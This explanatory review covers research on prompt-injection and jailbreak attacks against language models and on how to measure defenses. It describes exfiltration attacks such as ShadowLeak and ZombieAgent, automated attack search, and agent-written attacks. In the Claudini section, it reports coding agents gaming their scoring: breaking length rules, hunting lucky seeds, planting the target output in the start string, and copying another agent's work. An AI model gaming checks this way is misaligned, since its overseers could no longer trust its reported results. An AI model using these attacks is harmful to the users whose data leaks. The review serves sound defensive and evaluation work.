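Google DeepMind continuously runs automated attacks against past, current and planned versions of its Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which an attacker plants text in an email or calendar invitation to make Gemini send the attacker a private detail from the user's conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker can't see the conversation, so the same text has to work on many different conversations.

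Three programs search for such a text:

- Actor-Critic uses one language model to write injections and another to suggest improvements, guided by how likely Gemini is to make the harmful tool call.
- Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that make the harmful call more likely.
- TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, sees only Gemini's output and prefers injections whose output comes closest to the harmful call.

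In every scenario, at least one program found a text that worked against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of the test conversations. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to find.

Shi and colleagues then tested eight added defenses, first with attacks built against the undefended model and then with attacks adapted to the defended one. The adapted attacks did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations. They did worse in the other eight, perhaps because of an effect like gradient masking. An evaluator who ran only the adapted attacks would have overestimated the defenses in those eight combinations.

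For Gemini 2.5, the team trained the model on a large collection of successful injections paired with safe responses. They first tested it on 1,799 prompts containing injections that had been effective against Gemini 2.0. Success fell from 92% to 18%. Then they ran the search programs on the new model itself:

| Scenario and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
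| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues write that without these further tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness. However, the gap between 18% and 94.6% exaggerates the effect of adapting the attack, because 18% is an average over many injections and 94.6% is for the best injection found in a single scenario.

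They report an average reduction of about 47 percentage points across all six rows. Much of it comes from Beam Search, but an attacker would use TAP instead. Against the best of the three attacks, training lowered the success rate by 46 points for email but only 5 for the calendar. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the protection may not have carried over well to unfamiliar tools.

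A warning in the prompt not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, which hadn't had the training, so most of the reduction in this case came from the warning. The warning could also stop Gemini from sharing information that the user wants shared. The tests covered only the model, and Google adds other protections in its products.

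Continuous testing helps mainly because each round supplies training data for the next version. Google can also repeat the search for attacks on that version, so it doesn't have to assume that the old attacks still represent the new ones.

### ChatGPT's rules about links

OpenAI's patching of links in ChatGPT is less encouraging. On 18 June 2025, the security company Radware told OpenAI about an attack it called ShadowLeak, in which a malicious email could make ChatGPT's research agent send data from a user's Gmail account to an attacker without the user clicking anything. OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). After the fix, ChatGPT could open links only exactly as it received them, so it couldn't add private data to an address.

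Radware (2025) announced ShadowLeak on 18 September. Eight days later, it reported a new attack to OpenAI that obeyed the rule about links and still got data out. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, almost twelve weeks after the report, and Radware (2026) made the attack public on 8 January. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in such findings, but the timeline in its *ZombieAgent* shows that Bugcrowd, which handled the report, reproduced the attack within days.

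According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, ChatGPT now refuses to open links from emails unless they are already publicly known. This looks better than the first rule, which restricted what ChatGPT could do to an address, because limiting which addresses it can contact is closer to the actual danger. Neither rule stops the model from obeying a malicious email, and the new one presumably also blocks some links that users want to open, such as a private link to a shared document.

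### Prompt-injection results in system cards

Some developers now publish success rates for prompt injection in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and they increasingly report how many attempts the attacker had. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred.

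Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has separate sections for outside testing and for adaptive attacks on agents that write code, operate a computer or browse the web. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the card's results for another Gray Swan test. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and comparing that rate with Opus 5's 15-attempt rate would hide most of the difference between the two models.

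Anthropic published this comparison, in which its own models came first, but the gap is large. The previous model, Opus 4.8, had a rate of 5.5% on the same test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The headline refers to a separate result, in which attacks on the browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

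Results for one kind of agent are also a poor guide to results for another. According to VentureBeat, the Opus 4.8 card's figures for four settings differ by a factor of ten. The Opus 4.6 card's figures, reproduced by Superalign, vary even more. An adaptive attacker with 200 attempts never succeeded against a coding agent, but succeeded 78.6% of the time against an agent that operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic's added safeguards lowered that rate to 57.1%.

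### What a higher attack cost is worth

Sharma and colleagues give a simple argument that a safeguard can be useful even if people sometimes get past it. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner needs reliable help with each. Their most successful bounty participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each of $N$ steps has an independent 60% chance of such an answer, the chance of getting all of them is

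$$0.6^N,$$

or about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. They present this only as an illustration. The steps may not be independent, and an attacker can look elsewhere for a missing answer. A universal jailbreak would also defeat the argument, because it works on nearly every step.

The defender doesn't have this advantage against prompt injection. An attacker succeeds if one email leaks one password, and can send the same email to thousands of people. If the 2% rate for Opus 5 held for real targets, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 10,000 users would succeed against about 200.

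The price of the computation is a poor measure of protection in either case. UK AISI spent only $330 on computation to break Anthropic's classifiers, but it also needed months of expert work and 660,000 queries from accounts that nobody would ban. An ordinary attacker would have to spread those queries over many accounts without the company connecting them. But only the first attacker has to do the expert work, because once a working jailbreak circulates, others can copy it until the company notices and blocks it. The speed of the response therefore matters as much as the strength of the filter.

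The opposing view is that each patch stops only the last attack. Briefly's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* excerpts a press report's prediction that the cycle of fixes and bypasses will continue indefinitely. Willison (2025) rejects the common reply that no security measure works every time. Correctly separating commands from data stops SQL injection completely, and if a programmer makes a mistake, correcting it restores full protection. There is no such correction for a defense that stops 99% of prompt injections.

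The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token from all the text it has received. This is a strong argument against expecting better training to solve the problem, but it applies less to systems such as CaMeL, which enforce security outside the model.

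Schneier agrees that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The figures for Opus 5 support his view, but the Gemini study shows that such progress is easy to overestimate. The ShadowLeak sequence fits the pessimistic view better, though it covers only one product feature.

ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's advice to reduce both the chance of an attack and the damage it can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. By that standard, a 2% attack success rate might be acceptable for an agent that drafts replies for a person to check, but not for one that can transfer money by itself.

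## AI agents that write the attacks

A small number of specialists did most of the re-tests since 2016, reading each defense and writing an attack for it. Tramèr's group argued in 2020 that no program could automate this work. If AI agents can now do it, designers could test every defense this way before publishing it, and attackers could use the same agents afterward.

The first serious attempt, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), came within a year. It describes a program that splits known attacks into reusable parts and searches for the combination that works best against a given defense. The program partly rediscovered some handcrafted attacks and improved on others. But it could only combine parts that people had given it, and its designers expected experts to keep inventing new types of attack. In principle, an agent that reads a paper, edits code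 and runs experiments isn't limited to parts that people supply.

### AutoAdvExBench

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language-model agents could do the specialists' whole job on defenses for image classifiers. The researchers started with almost all of the 612,495 preprints posted to one server over ten years and narrowed them down to 211 varied defenses with public code. Most of the code wouldn't run after a few hours of work, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The researchers added 24 more from a Google self-study course, which rewrites published defenses as simply as possible so that students can practice breaking them.

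For each defense, the agent can use the paper, the code, a working version of the classifier and 1,000 images. It has to return altered versions of the images, with changes no larger than 8/255 for photographs and 0.3 for MNIST digits. The attack succeeds if the defense's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

That criterion is easy to check but crude. If a defense scores 90% on unaltered images and its paper reports 80% under attack, an attack that cuts accuracy to 46% refutes the paper's claim but still counts as a failure. A perfect score may also be impossible. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network keeps 44.04% accuracy under the strongest attack recorded on RobustBench, slightly more than half of its 87.14% on unaltered images.

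General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works through four steps, much as a person would:

1. Write a function that takes an image and returns the defended classifier's probabilities.
2. Make the function differentiable, so that it has a gradient.
3. Take a single gradient step, to check that the gradient points somewhere useful.
4. Extend this to an attack with many steps.

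They tried the agent with several models. The version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at the ICML conference a few months later added a newer model, Claude Opus 4, and an ensemble of agents:

| Attacker | Exercise-style defenses broken | Real research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
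| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defenses. Tests on the exercises alone would not have shown most of this progress.

### Why real code was harder

Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. The largest drop came before any attack had begun. Many defenses alter the image with long stretches of ordinary Python, which the agent struggled to convert into operations a neural-network library can handle. With some randomized defenses, it had a correct function but didn't realize it was correct, because the outputs never matched exactly.

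No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in TensorFlow 1, an outdated version of Google's machine-learning library. The agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version.

Gradient masking stopped some of the remaining attacks. In one case, the agent invented a gradient for a step that had none, and it returned the sum of the input pixels. The code ran, but the resulting direction was useless. When an attack reached the last step with a masked gradient, the agent never found a fix, although the basic fixes had been public since 2018.

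In early 2025, at least, the agents seem to have failed mostly at engineering rather than for lack of ideas. Access to the defense's paper did not help and sometimes made the results worse. Even when Carlini and colleagues supplied a published attack on the same defense, the success rate did not rise significantly.

These figures are old for this field. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody appears to have published results for models from 2026. The best result from a single model rose from 21% to 30% between the two versions of the paper, so current agents would probably do better than 37%, though it is unclear by how much.

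### Claudini

An agent has a much easier time when somebody has already done the engineering. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents clean code for more than 30 known attacks on language models and a script that scores any new one. They used a loop called autoresearch, in which the agent rewrites an attack algorithm, the script runs it with a fixed amount of computation, and the agent uses the score to plan its next version.

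The algorithms are related to GCG, and the score is GCG's loss averaged over the tokens of the required output. A loss of 0.12 means that the model gives the required tokens a geometric mean probability of about 89%, while a loss of 2.12 means about 12%.

In one experiment, the agents practiced on small, ordinary models with randomly chosen outputs. The table gives the loss on the practice cases and on new ones. The tuned method is the best result from Optuna, a standard program that adjusts an algorithm's settings without changing its design.

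| Source of the attack | Practice cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Best known method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Best known method, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 |

Panfilov and colleagues then ran the resulting algorithms against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model not used during the practice. On 50 test instructions, the best algorithms from Opus and Kimi succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best tuned method. In another experiment, they attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that checks content against a safety policy. The best agent-written attack succeeded on up to 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while earlier methods succeeded on less than 50%.

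An earlier abstract of *Claudini* reported a larger advantage on Meta-SecAlign, comparing the same 100% with 56% for the best existing attack. The revised comparison reduces the lead from 44 percentage points to 18, which shows that researchers can underestimate old attacks as well as overestimate new defenses.

### What the agents needed from people

Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm in the agents' attacks, which mostly merged two or three published methods and tuned the settings. The agents' most original contributions were ways to escape when a search got stuck, such as going back to the best string so far and replacing some of its tokens at random.

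The agents relied heavily on the library of earlier attacks. Without it, their best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12, which is worse than the 1.70 that Optuna reached by tuning an existing human-designed method. Internet access did not make up for the missing library. Experts had therefore supplied most of the ideas, although the agents combined them better than anyone had before. Panfilov and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on what agents can do, partly because their loop allowed only complete attack runs and no small exploratory experiments.

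People also had to catch the agents cheating. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began exploiting the scoring, for example by making the string longer than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. The practice loss fell sharply, but the attack did no better on the held-out cases. GPT-5.5 took only eight attempts to find a shortcut that placed the required output in the starting string. That version had the lowest loss on the practice task but did worse against Meta-SecAlign than the tuned older method. In another run, an agent detected a second agent working on the same processors and tried to copy its solutions.

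Another reason not to read the Meta-SecAlign result as automated adaptive testing is that the agents never saw that defense. They produced a stronger general-purpose optimizer, which happened to be enough. An adaptive attack in Athalye's sense begins with how a particular defense works, and the AutoAdvExBench agents did very badly at that part of the job.

### An agent aimed at one defense

Five of the six people behind *Claudini* later helped to design a defense and had an agent attack it. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, change how much attention a language model pays to untrusted text. A model has many attention heads, each of which controls how strongly one token draws on earlier tokens. The defense labels every token by its source and gives each head a set of adjustable gates. When a trusted token draws on earlier text, the weight on token $j$ becomes

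$$\tilde a_j = \frac{\sigma(g_{c_j})\,e^{s_j}}{\sum_k \sigma(g_{c_k})\,e^{s_k}},$$

where $s_j$ is the head's usual score for that token, $c_j$ is the token's label, and $\sigma(g)$ is a gate between 0 and 1. If a trusted and an untrusted token have equal scores and their gates are 1 and 0.1, the weights become about 0.91 and 0.09 instead of 0.5 each. In GPT-OSS-20B, a small open OpenAI model, training sets only 18,432 of these gate values and leaves the model's own weights alone.

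For the white-box test, GPT-5.6 Sol started from the best *Claudini* attack and spent 50 rounds adapting it to the defended model, using six AgentDojo cases for practice. Shilov and colleagues then measured how many arithmetic operations the final attack needed to succeed on half of the test cases:

| Test set | No defense | SecAlign's training method | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | about $2.2\times10^{16}$ | about $2.3\times10^{16}$ | about $6\times10^{16}$ |
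| InjecAgent | about $0.9\times10^{16}$ | about $0.9\times10^{16}$ | $3.0\times10^{16}$ |

The defense made the attack take roughly three times as much computation, while SecAlign's method added almost none. Under the older standard from image classifiers, that increase alone doesn't make a defense robust. Shilov and colleagues claim only that their defense is harder to attack than the alternatives, and write that "no finite evaluation can establish security".

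They also used RL-Hammer, which needs only the target's responses. Its highest success rate was 97% against the undefended model, 85% against SecAlign's method and 10% against Heads of Security. The 10% came from an attacker trained against SecAlign's method. An attacker trained against Heads of Security reached 3%, probably because it succeeded so rarely in training that it had little to learn from.

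Those figures are for the model's medium reasoning setting. At the low setting, an attacker trained against the defense reached 36%. A designer who ran only the direct attack at the medium setting could have reported 3% as the result of an adaptive test.

### Should an agent's attack be the minimum test?

Panfilov and colleagues propose that every new defense should have to withstand an attack from an autoresearch agent before its robustness claims are considered credible. This is a sensible rule for rejecting weak claims. Computation costs less than expert time, and even the 2025 agents used only $0.51 to $3.74 in model fees per defense. An agent trying to improve a score will also find many of the mistakes made in earlier evaluations, such as too few steps or a badly chosen step size.

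But the proposal doesn't define what it means to withstand the attack. Heads of Security failed half the time once the attacker had enough computation, but still did clearly better than the alternative. Plotting the success rate against computation would be more informative than reporting a pass or a fail.

A defense could also pass without being robust. In 2025, all 16 TensorFlow 1 defenses would have passed because the agents couldn't use the library. Untidy code could accidentally let a defense pass in the same way. A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if someone shows that the agent ran the defense correctly and can break a similar defense with a known weakness.

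A single attacking agent is a weak test. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three language models attack agents over repeated rounds. Together, the three models found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best model did alone, but they also had three times as many attempts, which may explain some of the gain.

Expert knowledge still seems to help. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that people as a group beat their search program. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), combinations of jailbreak techniques chosen with expert guidance produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random combinations against both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither method produced any against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Random search is a weak baseline, so the comparison doesn't show that experts would beat a current agent.

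A minimum test can also become the score everyone aims for, as AutoAttack did. This has arguably begun to happen with prompt injection. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark that writes new injections for each defense it tests. Static attacks had almost no success against five of its ten defenses, and the adapted attacks did better against all of these except Progent. Within three months, *CoDeL* (2026) used AutoDojo to report an attack success rate of 8.1% against a new defense, compared with 18.9% against Meta SecAlign.

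CoDeL's designers did not train on AutoDojo, and a benchmark that adapts is much harder to game than a fixed list of prompts. But the program that adapts the attacks is public, so later designers can adjust a defense until the program can't break it. Using newer models as attackers would help, but then scores from different years couldn't be compared.

### Who gains from cheap attacks

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a system that can find and exploit weaknesses for testing can also do so in real attacks. Panfilov and colleagues see little potential for serious misuse of their results, because the attacks need the target's gradients and are not dramatically stronger than earlier attacks.

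For a closed model, that requirement favors the defender, because the company has the weights and can run a white-box agent before release, while an outsider can't. The advantage is partial, since other automated attacks don't need gradients. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent rewrites an entire program for generating jailbreaks and improves it using three judges' assessments of the target's answers. UK AISI's search against Anthropic's classifiers needed even less feedback, although people had spent months developing the search.

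Open models are in a worse position because attackers also have the weights. The developer can test a model only with the agents that exist before its release, but attackers can use any better agent that comes out later. The developer also can't patch the copies that people have already downloaded.

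## What a reported robustness number measures

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a measured attack success rate (ASR) is a lower bound on the rate an attacker can achieve. If a defense's designers report that 2% of attacks succeeded, an attacker can succeed at least 2% of the time.

The bounds hold only for the cases that someone tested. If an attack succeeds on 8 of 40 test cases, the worst-case rate on those 40 cases is at least 20%. But the 40 cases are a sample, and the rate over all similar cases could plausibly be from about 10% to 35%. If the testers picked cases that were easy to attack, that rate could be even lower. The bounds also depend on every recorded success being real. This is safe to assume when the test is whether an image classifier gave the wrong label, but not when someone has to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

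### Repeated attempts

If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and a 63% chance in 100, so an attack success rate (ASR) means little without the number of tries.

Real tries are rarely independent, partly because some requests get past a defense much more easily than others. The table shows three situations in which a single try succeeds 1% of the time on average. For each situation, it gives the share of requests that succeed at least once when the attacker keeps repeating each request.

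| Chance of success per try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 10% for one request in ten, zero for the rest | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 100% for one request in a hundred, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% |

This unevenness always makes the result lower than the formula predicts from the average, because extra tries don't help with requests that never succeed or already have. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the unevenness with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Under that model, the chance that all $N$ tries fail shrinks roughly as $N^{-a}$, where $a$ is one of the curve's two parameters. This is far slower than the exponential decline in the simple formula.

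If the attacker picks a new random request for every try, however, the simple formula is correct when it uses the average chance of success. Someone who wants the answer to one particular question is in the first case, while someone who emails the same injection to thousands of people and needs only one of their assistants to obey it is closer to the second.

The Decoder reported in 2025 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two rates would have been higher, at 38% and 99%.

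Dependence between tries can also help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on later tries. Against Data Sentinel, for example, the attack program failed completely at first and later succeeded every time. A company that closes suspicious accounts lowers that chance.

Researchers sometimes compare attacks that had very different numbers of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study in which the Generation Exploitation attack scored 89% on the 2023 model Llama 2 13B and GCG scored 31%. Generation Exploitation sampled eight answers at each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to pick the best of the 392. GCG got one answer at the end of its search. With 392 independent tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once 98% of the time.

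Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, the best method, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, scored 88%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the apparent strength of some jailbreaks may come from the number of tries.

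### Single messages and whole conversations

In a conversation, an attacker can react to a refusal by rephrasing the request or splitting it into parts that look harmless. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report for the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with single messages and with attacks spread over several turns. Each model received 2,006 single messages, and the 15 models together received 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table gives the ASR for seven of the models.

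| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

The single-turn scores don't predict the multi-turn scores well. GPT-5.4 looks far safer than Nova 2 Lite on the single-turn tests but much less safe on the multi-turn tests. The Grok result is especially useful because it compares the same model on the same tests with reasoning mode on and off. Turning it on halved the multi-turn rate.

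All three Amazon models in the study had a lower ASR in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. An attacker who can send several messages can also stop after one, so with the same requests and techniques, extra turns should never lower the ASR. The two tests therefore probably differ in more than the number of turns. An attacker facing Nova 2 Lite could use single messages instead, so the multi-turn ASR of 7.89% would be a misleading estimate of that model's weakness.

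Conley and Chang acknowledge other limits. Cisco's team selected some of the prompts because they had high success rates, and Conley and Chang did not recheck the original testers' judgments of which attacks succeeded. The tests left out the filters and instructions that a finished product adds. The margins of error treat the 6,986 multi-turn attacks as independent, although these came from only 1,456 conversations, so the real margins are probably wider.

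Cisco sells AI security products. In its announcement of the study, it argues that protection has to move outside the model and says the findings are meant to inform products such as Cisco AI Defense. This commercial interest is a good reason to want an independent replication, particularly of the exact rates.

### Judges that miscount

Because reading thousands of answers is slow and expensive, researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, decide whether a jailbreak worked. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that for single tries the expected measured rate is

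$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose the true attack success rate (ASR) is 2%, and the judge recognizes 90% of successes but counts 5% of failures as successes. The measured ASR will be about 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, because failures far outnumber successes. The measured ASR is then no longer a lower bound.

A judge's errors can also make two equally safe models look different. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against both models. For one model, the judge correctly labels 90% of successes but counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. For the other model, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is about 80% for both models.

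*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against human labellers. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and kept the answers that a first judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers read 6,642 of those answers and rated 1,437, about 22%, as harmful. (The paper attaches its two percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are clear.) The labellers rated whether the model had complied with the request, not whether its instructions would work, so even some of the 22% may have been useless to an attacker.

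The researchers also gave a balanced selection of these answers to four other judges, which did little better than guessing. The title exaggerates what this means for ordinary use, because the first judge had already flagged every answer in the selection. The judges would probably do much better on a normal mixture that includes many plain refusals. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, since on some types of request nearly all gave the same wrong verdict.

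The judge's errors matter most for attacks that generate many answers, because a search through thousands of answers will collect the judge's mistakes along with any real successes. Best-of-N, one attack in the study, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request. In one comparison it had the highest measured ASR, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people considered harmful. This correction is rough, because when the judge flags several answers to one request, the chance that at least one is harmful is higher than the chance for a single answer.

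*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeatedly sent unchanged requests to a model and scored the results in three ways. The success rate was 100% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 50% when a model judged the answers, and an estimated 42% in an informal manual review.

Judges can also miss successful attacks. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of harmful answers could raise the share that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered the answers to evade detection, some judges classified every harmful answer as safe. A defense that changes how a model writes could therefore lower the measured ASR without making the answers safer.

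Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, that a defense may contain a filter that resembles the judge, so that both miss the same harmful answers. If the defense used the judge itself to block answers, its measured attack success rate would be zero however many harmful answers got through.

Checking the recorded successes by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did, removes the false ones. The ASR is then a lower bound again for the tested cases, because the only remaining errors are successes that the judge missed. Prompt-injection benchmarks can often avoid the problem by checking whether the agent took a specific action, such as sending an email.

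### Comparing results from different tests

Two success rates can both be accurate and still not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical study that measures three-year survival under one treatment and two-year survival under another. No statistical test or larger sample can fix that comparison. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that one family of attacks ranked first under one evaluation procedure and last under another. Two attacks also swapped places when the researchers changed how many attempts each attack got and how those attempts were arranged.

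An attack success rate may not measure safety, because some of the test requests may be harmless. In the set of 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused, one supposedly harmful request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They also examined the set's ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be acceptable for two. The set's creators had reported an attack success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had presented it as a failure to enforce the policy. Answering a harmless request isn't a failure, so that rate isn't a lower bound on how often an attacker could get harmful answers.

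Companies often update closed models without announcing it. Rando and colleagues note that researchers then can't tell whether a new result differs because of the defense or because the model changed.

*Beware the Black-Box* tested nine image defenses on the same datasets and, where possible, with the same network design, so its results are a better measure of the defenses' relative strength than numbers collected from nine separate papers. The attacker had part or all of the training data and could query the defense for labels, which it used to train a substitute network to attack. Seven of the nine defenses improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network.

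### Blocking legitimate work

A defense can lower the attack success rate by refusing everything, and this is harder to notice when it refuses only some requests. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nasr and colleagues found that the Protect AI filter cut the static attack's success rate from 30% to 15% and the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. A program that stopped half of all tasks at random would give almost the same two results. Those two numbers alone are therefore no evidence that the filter can distinguish attacks from legitimate work, though they don't show that it works at random either.

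Even a low rate of false alarms can be too high if attacks are rare. Suppose one email in 1,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 90% of injections but blocks 1% of ordinary mail. It will block about eleven legitimate emails for every attack it stops. Whether that is acceptable depends on the damage an attack would do and on how easily a person can release a blocked email.

Jia and colleagues recommend scoring a defended model on many ordinary tasks with known correct answers, and reporting a detector's misses and false alarms separately. Reporting the attack success rate at several settings of the filter would also help, because a designer can otherwise choose a strict setting for the security test and a lenient one for the usefulness test.

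### Which defenses researchers re-test

Nasr's group and Tramèr's group didn't choose their defenses at random, so the failure rates they found don't apply to defenses in general. Four of the nine defenses in *Beware the Black-Box* were also among the thirteen that Tramèr's group studied, so those two studies aren't fully independent evidence.

The published record probably makes defenses look worse than they are. Researchers who break a well-known defense have a result to publish, while those who fail to break one may drop the project. But selection could also have the opposite effect. Researchers may prefer to attack prominent defenses, which could be better than average, and ignore many weak ones because nobody uses them.

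Some studies did start from a defined group of defenses. Athalye's group tested all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and seven failed at least partly. Because reviewers had selected these defenses for one conference in one year, the result describes that conference well but is weaker evidence about other years. Even if the nine were a random sample, the data would be compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 40% to 97%.

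AutoAdvExBench started from a much larger pool, almost every preprint on one server over ten years, but it includes only defenses whose code its researchers could get to run. The 37% that its agents broke reflects the agents' skill in 2025 as well as the defenses. A trustworthy estimate of the overall failure rate would require a random sample of published defenses, similar effort by expert attackers on each one, and a commitment to publish every failed attack.

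The existing record is still strong evidence that a very weak defense can score very well on a static test. Several clear examples are enough to support this conclusion, and selection can't create them.

### How realistic the attacker should be

Most real attackers don't have a defense's weights, its source code or a cluster of processors. Apruzzese and colleagues made this objection to worst-case testing in the title of their 2022 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had already questioned whether real attackers are limited to tiny changes in an image, since someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign.

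A standard image test can make the attacker stronger than most real ones in one respect, by giving full access to the model, and weaker in another, by allowing each pixel value to change by only 8 steps out of 255.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defense shouldn't depend on attackers not knowing how it works. Attackers observed before a defense is in use have also had no reason to adapt to it, so a test based on their behavior is likely to overestimate the defense's robustness once it protects something valuable.

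A defense that fails a worst-case test may still be worth using. Suppose every attempt would succeed without a filter, 99% of attempts reuse known attacks, and the filter stops 95% of those. It would prevent about 94% of successful attacks even if every adaptive attack got through. The remaining attacks might still do most of the damage, because people willing to adapt an attack may also have the most to gain.

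Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argue that these questions are harder for language models than for image classifiers. There is no formal definition of a harmful answer and no natural limit on what the attacker may write. It also isn't clear what should count as an attack. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful passage and it does, the output is harmful, but the user has learned nothing new.

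They also argue that defenses are harder to test during development because designers can't easily turn "harmful" into a loss that a program can maximize. Coding agents have since improved some attack programs, but better search methods don't settle which loss to maximize.

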